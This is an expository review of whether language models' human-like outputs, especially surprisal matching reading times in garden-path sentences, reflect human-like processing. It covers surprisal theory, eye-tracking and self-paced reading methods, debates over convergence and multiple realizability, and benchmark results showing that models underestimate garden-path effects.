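# Human-like outputs produced by non-human processing in language models

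## Surprisal, reading times and the sentences used to test them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. Models learn mostly from text and not from experiments on readers, yet they reproduce many patterns that psychologists first found in people. Words that slow readers down tend to have a low probability in the model. When the opening of a sentence misleads people, the model's probability usually drops at the word where they discover the mistake. Researchers disagree about what these matches show about how the model works internally, because two systems can produce the same output through different processes. Psychologists of language have long faced a similar problem with people, whose mental processes they have to infer from reading times and eye movements. Researchers now use these psychologists' methods to compare people with models.

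Most readers of the sentence "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial" at first understand that the suspect sent a file to someone. The word "deserves" then does not fit, because the sentence already seems to have its verb. The sentence is grammatical, but it means that somebody else sent the file to the suspect. A language model typically gives "deserves" a lower probability here than in "The suspect who was sent the file deserves further investigation", where "who was" prevents the misunderstanding. This lower probability matches the readers' difficulty with the word. But Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences of this kind, and found that at the unexpected verb, readers often jumped back to reread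 earlier words. A standard language model has no such step. It passes each word through the same layers of computation and continues to the next word even after giving "deserves" a low probability.

The rereading is an example of a processing signature, a measurable trace of how a system produced an answer. Two children may both answer 84 to "seven times twelve", one by recalling the multiplication table and the other by adding seven twelves. The time they take might distinguish the two methods even though the answer does not, because adding takes longer the more twelves there are. Psychologists call it a dissociation when two systems agree on one measure but differ on another where they should also agree if they worked the same way.

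### Surprisal

Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the fragment "I purchased a", which "banana" continues more naturally than "cassowary". Suppose, to have some round figures, that a model gives "banana" a probability of 1/64 in this context and "cassowary" a probability of 1/65,536. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, and with a logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit:

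surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. "Banana", with a probability of 1 in 64 (2⁶), has a surprisal of 6 bits, and "cassowary", with a probability of 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶), has 16 bits. The 10-bit difference means that "banana" is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as "cassowary".

On this scale, differences between small probabilities matter a great deal. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) that the step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 is as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.99, since both multiply the probability by 99. Psychologists want language models largely because their older tool, the cloze task, measures small probabilities poorly. In a cloze task, volunteers complete a fragment,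 and the share who write a given word serves as its probability. This works well enough for likely words, but separating two very unlikely ones could take millions of volunteers, and the words that matter most in this research are very unlikely.

Surprisal theory is the hypothesis that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal:

effort(wₜ) ∝ −log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the current word and w₁ … wₜ₋₁ are the words before it. P is the reader's probability, which researchers cannot observe directly, so they use a language model's probability instead. If the prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, or the model's probabilities may differ from the reader's.

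It is not obvious why effort should follow a logarithm of probability, and there are two well-known derivations. The earlier one comes from Hale, in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), and starts from a grammar whose rules carry probabilities. At any point in a sentence, some set of grammatical structures is still compatible with the words so far, and their probabilities add up to a total. The next word rules some of those structures out, so the total falls (or at best stays the same). Hale takes the work done at a word to be this ruling out of structures, and measures it by comparing the total before the word with the total after it:

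surprisal(wₜ) = log₂ (total before wₜ / total after wₜ)

Hale's main example is the familiar sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell." People assume the horse is doing the racing until they reach "fell", which fits only if someone raced the horse past the barn. Hale wrote a toy grammar of fourteen rules and took the crucial probabilities from a sample of 500 parsed sentences, in which plain noun phrases like "the horse" were about seven times as common as ones with a clause attached in this way. Every word before "fell" has a surprisal of one bit or less. "Fell" has a surprisal of about 5.9 bits, which means the grammar gives it about a one-in-sixty chance of coming next.

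Hale's parser keeps every possible structure going at once, and at "fell" it only drops the ones that had been most probable, because they do not fit the word. It has no separate repair step. In older theories, a reader commits to one structure, or a few, and when a later word does not fit, must give up that analysis and build another, a step called reanalysis.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula by asking how much a word changes the reader's mind. The reader in this account has some degree of belief in each complete structure the sentence might turn out to have, and each new word shifts those beliefs. Levy measures the size of the shift by relative entropy (also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

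D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) × log₂ [new(T) / old(T)]

The sum runs over the structures T that are still possible after the word. Suppose the reader assigns a total probability of one eighth to the structures in which "fell" comes next. When the reader sees "fell", the probability of every other structure drops to zero. The remaining probabilities must again add up to one, so each is multiplied by 8, and the logarithm in the formula is 3 bits for each structure. The sum is a weighted average of these logarithms, so it is also 3 bits. The surprisal of "fell" is 3 bits too, because the word's probability was one eighth. Levy proved that this sum equals the word's surprisal whatever the structures look like, as long as nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations at the same moment.

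The proof implies that, if surprisal theory is right, structure affects effort only through the word's probability. Levy calls this a "causal bottleneck". Any two systems that give the same probabilities to the same words yield the same predictions about difficulty, whatever happens inside them, so a neural network with no explicit grammar can stand in for Hale's parser. But even a perfect match between the network's surprisal and human reading times would not show whether it builds sentence structure as people do, or builds it at all.

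In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information. Marr's levels help to keep these questions apart. The computational level describes what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical medium that carries them out. The two children doing their sums agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Surprisal theory belongs at the computational level, though Yoshida and colleagues note that both derivations make some assumptions about steps. Hale's requires a reader who keeps all structures open in parallel, and Levy's treats a change of belief as a physical reallocation of resources in the brain, so that larger changes take more effort.

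### Measuring effort

Testing any of this requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption that lets researchers predict human behavior, such as reading time, from a quantity in a model, such as surprisal. It also requires a way to measure reading word by word.

The cheapest way to measure reading times is self-paced reading. The participant sees a row of dashes, and each key press reveals the next word and turns the previous one back into dashes. The time between presses is taken as the reading time for that word. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected data this way from 2,000 people over the internet. Each person read 92 sentences in about 25 minutes and answered a question after every one. Nobody saw more than four sentences of any one kind, because people read an odd construction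 faster after seeing it several times.

In self-paced reading, the reader cannot look back, and a single reading time covers everything that happens at a word, from recognising it to working out how it fits. Eye tracking avoids these limits by showing the whole sentence while a camera records where the eye rests (a fixation) and where it jumps (a saccade). Most jumps go forward. A jump back to an earlier word is a regressive eye movement, and rereading usually follows it. Timkey and colleagues derive four measures from such recordings. All four start from the first pass over a word, which is the time from when the eyes first land on it until they leave it, provided they have not already been further along in the sentence.

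- Forward reading time is the first-pass time on the word, counting only the occasions when the eyes then move on to the right.
- Regressions out is the share of first passes that end in a jump to the left.
- Regressive gaze duration is the first-pass time on the word on the occasions when the eyes then jump left.
- Regressive go-past time adds to that first-pass time all the time the reader then spends on the word and on earlier words, until the eyes finally move past it.

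In standard models of eye movements, forward reading time reflects the effort of processing a word when reading goes smoothly, and regressions are a sign that the reader has had trouble fitting the word into its context.

With either method, the effect of a hard word often shows up late. People press the key or move their eyes on before they have finished processing the word, which slows their reading of the words that follow. Psychologists call this spillover. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, estimated its size from self-paced reading times and the surprisals of a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Each bit of a word's surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time of the next word and a little under 0.4 milliseconds to each of the two after that, close to 2 milliseconds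 in all. It had no reliable effect on the reading time of the word itself. Language models have no spillover, so the linking hypothesis has to include it when relating surprisal to reading times.

### The test sentences

Newspaper text does little to distinguish the theories, because most of its sentences are easy to read and the theories agree about them. Experimenters therefore write sentences that become difficult at a known point. In a garden-path sentence, the opening favours one structure and later words force another. The word that rules out the favoured structure is called the disambiguating word.

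Three types of sentence recur in this research. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) illustrates them with examples that use nearly the same words, and "remained" is the disambiguating word in all three.

| Type | Garden-path sentence | First reading | Correct reading | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb / reduced relative (MV/RR) | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Someone fed lamb to the girl, and she remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm |
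| Noun phrase / sentential complement (NP/S) | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl came upon the lamb | The girl discovered that the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm |
| Noun phrase / zero complement (NP/Z) | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm |

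The control sentence differs from the ambiguous one by a word or two, or by a comma, which removes the ambiguity before the reader reaches "remained". The garden-path effect is the extra reading time or rereading at the disambiguating word, compared with the same word in the control. Because the word is the same in both sentences, its length and overall frequency cannot explain the difference. In self-paced reading, researchers usually include the next two words too, because of spillover.

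Hale had already made this kind of comparison by calculating surprisal under a small hand-built grammar. In "The banker told about the buy-back resigned", the last word has a surprisal of about 6.7 bits, compared with about 5.9 bits when the sentence begins "The banker who was told". The theory therefore predicts a garden-path effect in the right direction.

To compare the three types with one another, Huang and colleagues wrote 24 sets of sentences in which the disambiguating word and the two words after it are identical across the types. They searched a large corpus to make sure that each ambiguous verb occurs in the rarer construction without a disambiguating comma or "that". They also had people rate the control sentences for plausibility and rewrote the items until the average rating in each condition passed 5 on a 7-point scale. Without this step, readers might slow down just because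 a sentence described something odd.

The other kind of test sentence is ungrammatical. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the subject is "key", so the verb should be "was". People often miss this error, and sometimes make it themselves, because the plural noun "cabinets" is close to the verb. This tendency to accept or produce a verb that agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject is called agreement attraction. The natural comparison is "The key to the cabinet were rusty", which has the same error but no plural noun to attract the verb. One leading explanation, cue-based retrieval, is that people find a verb's subject by searching memory for matching features, and "cabinets" matches the plural verb. Rereading a garden-path sentence such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" can reveal a structure that works, but no rereading will make "The key to the cabinets were rusty"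 grammatical.

### From bits to milliseconds

Testing surprisal theory requires a way to convert surprisal, measured in bits, into reading time, measured in milliseconds. Van Schijndel and Linzen developed a method for doing this in garden-path research, and most later studies follow it. Participants read the test sentences mixed with fillers, which are ordinary sentences without a garden path. The eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues, for instance, used 40 fillers from news articles, magazines and fiction. The researchers compute the surprisal of every word in the fillers and fit a regression that predicts reading time from a word's surprisal, length, frequency and position in the sentence. The regression gives a rate in milliseconds per bit. They use that rate to predict the difference in reading time between the garden-path sentences and their controls, then compare the prediction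 with the measured difference.

The rate comes only from the easy sentences. If surprisal fully explains reading difficulty, each bit should add the same amount of reading time in every sentence, and the rate should apply to the hard sentences without adjustment. If readers also do some separate repair, the predicted reading times for the hard sentences should be too short.

Van Schijndel and Linzen use a calculation to show how demanding this test is. An earlier study by Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy had estimated that each bit of surprisal adds roughly 4 milliseconds to self-paced reading time, and another experiment had found a garden-path effect of 70 milliseconds for NP/Z sentences. For surprisal alone to produce that effect, the disambiguating word would need 70 / 4 = 17.5 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous sentence than in the control, making it 2¹⁷·⁵, or about 185,000, times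 less probable there. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the required difference doubles to 35 bits.

Surprisal can be tested on whether it predicts a slowdown at the right place, ranks sentence types in the right order of difficulty, and predicts the right number of milliseconds, with each test harder than the one before. Older theories of reanalysis mostly make no numerical predictions, so they cannot fail the last test in the same way. Surprisals from ordinary language models fall furthest short on that test when the sentences are garden paths. This shortfall does not necessarily refute the surprisal account, because the method assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. If each further bit added more reading time than the last, a rate estimated from easy words would be too low for hard ones, even for a reader who never reanalysed the sentence.

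### How a transformer reads

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles earlier words quite differently from a human reader. As Oh and Linzen describe it, a transformer represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), which it builds through attention, a weighted average over its vectors for the words so far. The weights depend on what is useful for the prediction, and a word from far back can receive as much weight as the last one. Attention can cover tens of thousands or even millions of words, so if "onions" occurred once several pages ago, the model can pick it out again when it is about to recur. Human readers forget parts of the text and confuse similar items. Even in the eleven-word sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", they struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt.

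In *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, Futrell, Gibson and Levy divide explanations of reading difficulty broadly into those based on expectation and those based on memory. Surprisal from a transformer reflects the expectations of a reader who forgets almost nothing. When it doesn't match the difficulty people have with a sentence, the cause could therefore be a repair step that the model lacks or a memory limit that it doesn't share.

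## Three views of what human-like output shows

Researchers who accept the same reading times and surprisals still disagree about what they show. Some think that when a model matches people on a task as hard as language, the model and the brain probably share some internal structure. Others think that models predict words much as readers do, but with more memory and knowledge than any reader has, so a model with less memory would match people better. A more sceptical group thinks a match shows at most that the two systems solve the same problem, not how each one solves it.

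Much of this debate took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long article together with short commentaries and a reply. In their article there, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that linguists can learn a good deal about language from language models, but that the models do not replace linguistic theory. The article received twenty-five commentaries.

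### Hard problems have few solutions

Futrell and Mahowald begin their case with vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons early in the visual system respond selectively to edges. Half a century later, engineers built AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs by what they show, for purely practical purposes. Networks of this kind, when trained to recognize objects, develop edge detectors in their early layers, though nobody designed them to. Units in their later layers also come to resemble later stages of visual processing in the primate brain, again without anyone designing the resemblance.

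To explain them, Futrell and Mahowald turn to the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed: the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Sorting a list of numbers is easy in this sense, and programmers know scores of methods. Vision has to be fast and reliable and has to cope with changing light, among much else. Each further requirement rules out some designs that met the others, so two systems that meet them all are more likely to be alike. Language makes comparable demands, since a speaker has to store words, use them in new contexts and do it all quickly. The inference runs as follows:

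1. Learning and using language is a hard problem, because a solution must satisfy many constraints at once.
2. The harder a problem is, the fewer kinds of solution it has.
3. People and large language models both solve this problem.
4. So people and language models probably have some internal structure in common.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) grant that convergence might not happen in practice. They mainly want to use models as a source of hypotheses about the brain.

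The second premise was at first an informal idea. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of it for artificial neural networks. In the simplest case, each unit in such a network adds up weighted signals from the layer below and then applies a bend to the result, for instance by turning every negative number into zero. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if one formula converts the signals in network A into those in network B for every input:

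signals in B = T × (signals in A) + a

Here T is a fixed table of weights and a is a fixed list of constants. T can mix units freely, so weak alignment does not require any unit in A to resemble a single unit in B. Strong alignment requires each unit in A to have its own counterpart in B, with the same signal up to a change of scale.

Their first theorem concerns networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. If the units in the lower layer did not correspond one to one, the bends would fall in different places in the two networks, and no such formula could line up the next layer. The units that the task makes use of must therefore match individually, and the theorem guarantees a minimum:

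share of matching units ≥ m / d

The layer has d units, and m is the smallest number of them with which a network of the same design can solve the task. If the task needs 800 of 1,000 units, at least 80 per cent of the units are guaranteed to match, but if it needs 50, the guarantee is only 5 per cent. A second theorem assumes alignment only at the final layer. In networks without redundant units, this implies alignment at the earlier layers too, except for settings of the weights that a random draw would almost never produce.

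These results are strong, but it is unclear how far they apply to people and language models. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained networks are free of redundant units, and whether training pushes networks towards the exceptional settings. The guarantee also weakens as the final layers of the two networks diverge, so a rough match supports much less than a close one. Most importantly, the theorems compare two solutions to the same task, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word and a person usually reads to understand the text. For systems that learn different tasks about the same world, Yamins and Nayebi point to the separate Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggests much less alignment and so far rests mostly on observation.

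In *Are Language Models Models?*, one of the commentaries, the computational linguist Philip Resnik (2026) disputes the first premise. He argues that language, unlike object recognition, is hard partly because it breaks up into very different subproblems. If so, each subproblem might be easy enough to allow several solutions. Futrell and Mahowald answer that psychologists have overstated the division, and cite experiments suggesting that people process grammar, meaning and context together.

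### Do models only track strings?

The third premise, that language models solve the problem of language at all, has its own critics. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics. As they see it, models are probabilistic systems that analyse strings of words, while human language rests on a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald find the same reasoning behind many objections, label it the "String Statistics Strawman", and set it out in four steps:

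1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like older statistical models, learn from the surface statistics of word strings.
3. Noam Chomsky established in 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. So language models do not model language.

Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical even though it is nonsense, and that the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Probably nobody had ever said either one, so a model that only counts word sequences would rate both as equally remote from English.

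Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion does not follow, because the data a system learns from do not limit what it can represent. Children learn language from sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only patterns of sound. A system can also have both probabilities and hierarchy, as the grammar that Hale used to calculate surprisal does.

Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has learned such structure, since raw probabilities cannot show this. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer. Experimenters therefore compare the probabilities of two verb forms in the same context, such as "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In results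 presented by Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 always gives the correct form the higher probability when the subject is plural, and does so 79 per cent of the time when it is singular. People get about 85 per cent of such sentences right.

A model could still reach these scores with a shortcut. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues tested for one by training models on English-like text in which the verb was always right next to its subject. Two rules fit that text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. The models nevertheless preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", as people do. I think this is better evidence than the GPT-2 scores, because the training text had no examples that could have taught the models the answer directly.

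Critics also point to how models learn. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that models often learn "impossible" languages, artificial ones with rules that no human language follows, as easily as real languages. They attribute the difficulty of those that are harder for models to learn to greater complexity or randomness. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on one of the disputed studies, disagree. In that study, GPT-2 learned ordinary English faster than every altered version, including one in which a marker had to appear exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) away from each verb. They add that people in another experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as well as the real language, so this test may not separate people from models.

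In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) treats the models' competence as a fact that language scientists should acknowledge and build on. But even completely refuting the string argument would settle only part of the question, because a model may represent which noun is the subject of a verb and still arrive at that representation by steps that no reader goes through.

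### Human-like prediction with too much memory

Oh and Linzen start from the mismatches. Readers predict upcoming words and so do language models, but the models have become "superhuman" at it. They have taken in more text than anyone could read, they forget little of it, and they can consult any earlier word of the current text without loss. The argument can be put like this:

1. People predict upcoming words as they read, and they read predictable words faster.
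2. Language models also predict upcoming words, but with more knowledge and better memory than readers have.
3. The extra knowledge and memory make many words less surprising to models than to people.
4. So a model with human-like knowledge and memory should match readers more closely.

On this view, a mismatch doesn't prove that people and models work in fundamentally different ways. A difference in memory alone could produce one, as garden-path sentences show. Oh and Linzen suggest that these sentences may be too easy for models because models can keep several possible structures open at once. Suppose that, just before the disambiguating word, a model still gives a probability of 1/32 to the structure that turns out to be correct, while a reader with less room in memory has let it fall to 1/1,024. If the word fits only that structure, and is equally likely within it for both, its surprisal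 is 5 bits higher for the reader than for the model, even though both are only predicting.

Van Schijndel and Linzen estimated that each bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time. At that rate, 5 bits add only about 10 milliseconds, while the garden-path effect in their worked example was 70 milliseconds. To explain an effect that large, memory limits would have to change the probabilities by far more than 5 bits, or each bit would have to add more time for hard words than for easy ones.

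Oh and Linzen's argument is in tension with the argument from convergence. Yamins and Nayebi report that vision networks that perform better on their task also tend to match brain recordings better. But Oh and Linzen point out that since about 2022, language models that predict text better have matched human reading times worse. A defender of convergence could reply that reading times are a poor guide to internal structure, or that models grew more like people until they became better than people at predicting text. The second reply concedes most of what Oh and Linzen claim.

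One worry is that their proposal is too easy to defend, because if a model with limited memory still fails to match readers, researchers can always change what it forgets. Oh and Linzen ask for new experiments on people as well as new models, because the existing data only partly capture the gap. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend comparing versions of a model that differ in design, training or size to find out which features the match depends on. The match would count for more if a memory limit fitted to one group of sentences also improved the predictions for another.

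Because of Levy's causal bottleneck, even a perfect fit between a forgetful transformer and human reading times would show only that limited prediction is enough to produce those times. Readers might still compute their predictions through quite different steps.

Oh and Linzen also do not assume that prediction explains everything about reading. They list as an open question which aspects of reading, such as eye movements, need some other principle. Linzen also co-authored the eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues, which found that prediction and difficulty with structure have different effects.

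Futrell and Mahowald share the hope that researchers can improve on current models. They warn against treating the limits of today's models as limits of the whole approach, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". They recall a 1980s dispute about a small network that learned English past tenses. Its critics, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, spent much of their argument on the odd way it encoded sounds. The criticism was correct, but it applied to one design choice that nobody building neural networks today would make.

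### The same problem, solved by different steps

Resnik asks the reader to imagine two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who arrive from another galaxy with billions of years of their own evolution behind them. Within a year they absorb nearly everything that people have ever written and become superb conversationalists. They also let scientists examine the insides of their heads. Why, Resnik asks, should anyone expect to find the same mechanisms there as in a human brain? Yet many people reason this way about language models, assuming that a system which does something so human so well must also be human-like inside. Resnik calls this the "argument from amazingness". The case against it can be laid out in the same form as the others:

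1. Systems can solve the same problem by quite different steps.
2. A match in output shows, at most, that two systems solve the same problem.
3. Nothing apart from their output suggests that language models and people use the same steps.
4. So a match in output gives little reason to think that the steps are the same.

Resnik supports the first premise with examples from biology and computing. Sharks and dolphins both hunt in the sea, but sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Programs can also calculate the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) in at least two ways. An iterative program keeps the last two numbers and adds them to get the next. A simple recursive program finds the tenth number by first finding the ninth and the eighth, then finds the ninth by finding the eighth again and the seventh, and so on.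 Both give 55 as the tenth number, but the iterative program needs 8 additions and the recursive one needs 54.

Timing the programs would distinguish them even though their answers could not, as with the two children who multiply seven by twelve. Resnik's argument therefore does not rule out processing signatures, such as reading times and eye movements, as evidence.

The third premise is more open to dispute. Resnik compares language models with laboratory animals. Researchers study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that mice share cancer pathways with people and that ferrets have similar lungs. Resnik sees no comparable evidence for language models. Futrell and Mahowald would answer that some exists, since the internal states of language models help predict activity in the brain's language areas. They accept that the evidence is less clear than it is for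 vision, partly because researchers cannot study language closely in other animals.

Futrell and Mahowald respond to the thought experiment by saying they would gladly study the aliens. In their analogy, dolphin scientists who were given sharks with easily examined brains would learn a lot about catching prey, including which parts of their own method are unnecessary. This seems right to me, but it does not really answer Resnik's point. Resnik agrees that language models are useful tools, for instance as a source of next-word probabilities, and denies only that their success makes them models of the human mind. The dolphins would learn that another animal can match their hunting by a different mechanism, which fits Resnik's view. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the remaining disagreement is about how likely one should consider convergence before looking inside the models.

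Multiple realizability, a related idea in philosophy, is the thesis that the same mental state can occur in systems with different physical makeups. It rests on a distinction Block and Fodor drew in 1972 between type and token physicalism. Type physicalism holds that each kind of mental state is one kind of physical state, so every pain, for example, is the same sort of event in a nervous system. Token physicalism requires only that each particular pain is some physical event, which could be of one sort in a person and another in an octopus. If token physicalism is true and type physicalism is false, minds can be physically quite diverse.

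Both defenders and sceptics of shared structure can appeal to multiple realizability. A defender can say that silicon and neurons might carry out the same steps, so the difference in material does not show that the steps differ. A sceptic can apply the same idea one level up in Marr's scheme, where different sets of steps can solve the same problem. Multiple realizability therefore does not settle the question, which depends on evidence about the steps themselves.

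Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of psycholinguistics. In the 1960s, researchers working on the Derivational Theory of Complexity hoped to explain how hard a sentence is by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. The theory is now a standard cautionary tale, and psychologists moved on to finer measurements and to questions about the steps of comprehension. Nair and Phillips see surprisal theory as a return to the older ambition of trying to explain one general measure of difficulty with one general measure of complexity. The measures are far better than in the 1960s, but surprisal still only predicts which words are hard and doesn't explain what people do when they encounter them.

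Nair and Phillips also object to assuming that predictability effects have the same source in language models and people. In a model, such an effect comes only from probabilistic inference, but psychologists have evidence that it has other sources in people. Model probabilities also fail to capture some human patterns, for example when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips would still use the probabilities as one component of theories that spell out how comprehension proceeds over time.

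### Block's talking machine

Nine years after his paper with Fodor, Block defended in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance and still differ in intelligence. The best-known argument for this involves a machine built to pass a conversation test of fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into the hour. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

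1. Such a machine could converse for the whole test as sensibly as a person.
2. The machine only looks up lines that its programmers thought of, so it has no intelligence of its own.
3. So conversing like an intelligent being is not enough for intelligence, and the way a system produces its answers matters too.

No one could build this machine. If a speaker has ten sensible choices for each word, then 100 words of speech, which take less than a minute, could go 10¹⁰⁰ different ways. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not refute Block, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be possible in principle. Another objection is that the machine's behaviour is itself deficient, because it cannot respond once the hour is up. Block can make the table longer, but any finite table eventually runs out.

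The impossible size of the table does matter for language models, though. They have far too few weights to store a reply to every conversation, so they must generalise in some way, as the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues demonstrates on a small scale. Block's argument is compatible with the contravariance principle, because Block shows that human-like conversation does not logically guarantee any particular process, while the principle concerns which processes are likely when resources are limited and the task is hard. Ruling out the lookup table still leaves many possible processes between it and a human mind.

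### From a possible explanation to the actual one

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish two kinds of explanation, so that judging what a model explains need not be all or nothing. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate the first with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. Segregated neighbourhoods appeared even with such mild preferences. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it does not explain how any real city became segregated.

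In the same way, a language model that learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules undermines the belief that such learning is impossible. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that, to explain how people actually learn grammar, a model would have to take the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal parts that correspond to neural mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models do not meet these conditions. Shah and colleagues set a similar standard, and add that a good overall fit can hide a failure on the comparisons an experiment was designed to test.

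The three views make different predictions about several things that researchers can measure:

- How large are the effects? If prediction is all there is to reading difficulty, surprisal should give the right number of milliseconds for hard sentences as well as easy ones.
- What happens as models grow? Convergence suggests that better models should become more like people, while Oh and Linzen expect their extra memory and knowledge to pull them away.
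- Can researchers repair the mismatch? If memory and knowledge are the cause, human-like limits should remove it, including on sentences that played no part in the repair.
- Does the pattern across sentence types match? A model might underestimate every effect and still rank the types as people do, whereas a different order would be harder to blame on scale.
- What goes on inside? Similar effects could come from similar steps, such as searching memory for a verb's subject, or from steps that have no counterpart in people.

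## Does word prediction explain garden-path difficulty?

On Hale and Levy's account, "remained" in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" and "cassowary" after "I purchased a" are both hard to read because the reader gave them a low probability. Van Schijndel and Linzen call this a one-stage account, in contrast to two-stage accounts, which add a second stage, reanalysis. People read improbable words slowly in every kind of sentence, so a theory of reading needs to include prediction anyway. If prediction also explained garden paths, the second stage would be unnecessary.

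Language models partly support the one-stage account, because they generally predict a slowdown where readers slow down. But in the largest self-paced reading experiment, the predicted slowdown was only a tenth to a fortieth of the observed one.

### Ruling out simple explanations

Van Schijndel and Linzen first measured the shortfall with existing self-paced reading times from 297 people. Readers slowed down by an average of 15 milliseconds in NP/S sentences ("The girl found the lamb remained calm"), 22 in MV/RR sentences ("The girl fed the lamb remained calm") and 28 in NP/Z sentences ("When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm"). Two language models predicted a slowdown in all three types but always underestimated it. They also predicted slightly more difficulty for NP/S than for NP/Z, although readers slowed down more for NP/Z. Raising the number of milliseconds per bit would not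 solve the problem, because a rate that fitted the NP/S sentences would still be too low for the other two types.

Van Schijndel and Linzen checked three mundane reasons why the models might have predicted too little garden-path difficulty, one of which was the training text. Their main model was trained on Wikipedia, where sentences average 27 words, so it might have underestimated how surprising ordinary readers find complicated sentences. They trained a second model on soap opera dialogue, which averages nine words a sentence, and it made almost the same predictions.

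Both models could give words a low enough probability to predict a 28-millisecond effect, which rules out a ceiling on surprisal as an explanation. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that effect requires 14 extra bits of surprisal, which would put the disambiguating word at around 18 bits in the garden-path sentence. Both models regularly gave surprisals above 18 bits, especially in the filler sentences.

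Finally, the models might have failed to detect the ambiguity. To test this, van Schijndel and Linzen added up the probabilities of all the possible next words by part of speech. After an opening like "When Mary visited the doctor", the Wikipedia model favoured a comma or a preposition, both of which fit the reading in which Mary visited the doctor. In the control sentences, it favoured a verb. The model's predictions therefore matched the misleading structure that readers follow, but this raised the surprisal of the disambiguating word by far too few bits to explain the readers' difficulty.

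### Two thousand readers

The 2021 data came from too few people to rank the three types of sentence reliably, and no participant had read all three. Huang and colleagues designed their experiment with 2,000 participants to fix both problems. Each person read all three types, and between 220 and 440 people read each test sentence. They named the reading times the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark, and several later studies use it. The predictions came from the smallest version of GPT-2 and from an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a summary of the text after each word.

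Readers slowed down most at the word after the disambiguating word, by 202 milliseconds in MV/RR sentences, 150 in NP/Z and 64 in NP/S. The models predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds for MV/RR and similar amounts for the other two types, so they missed both the size of the effects and the large differences between them. Multiplying the predictions by 30 would roughly fit the MV/RR sentences, but would make the predicted slowdown for NP/S sentences about three times too large.

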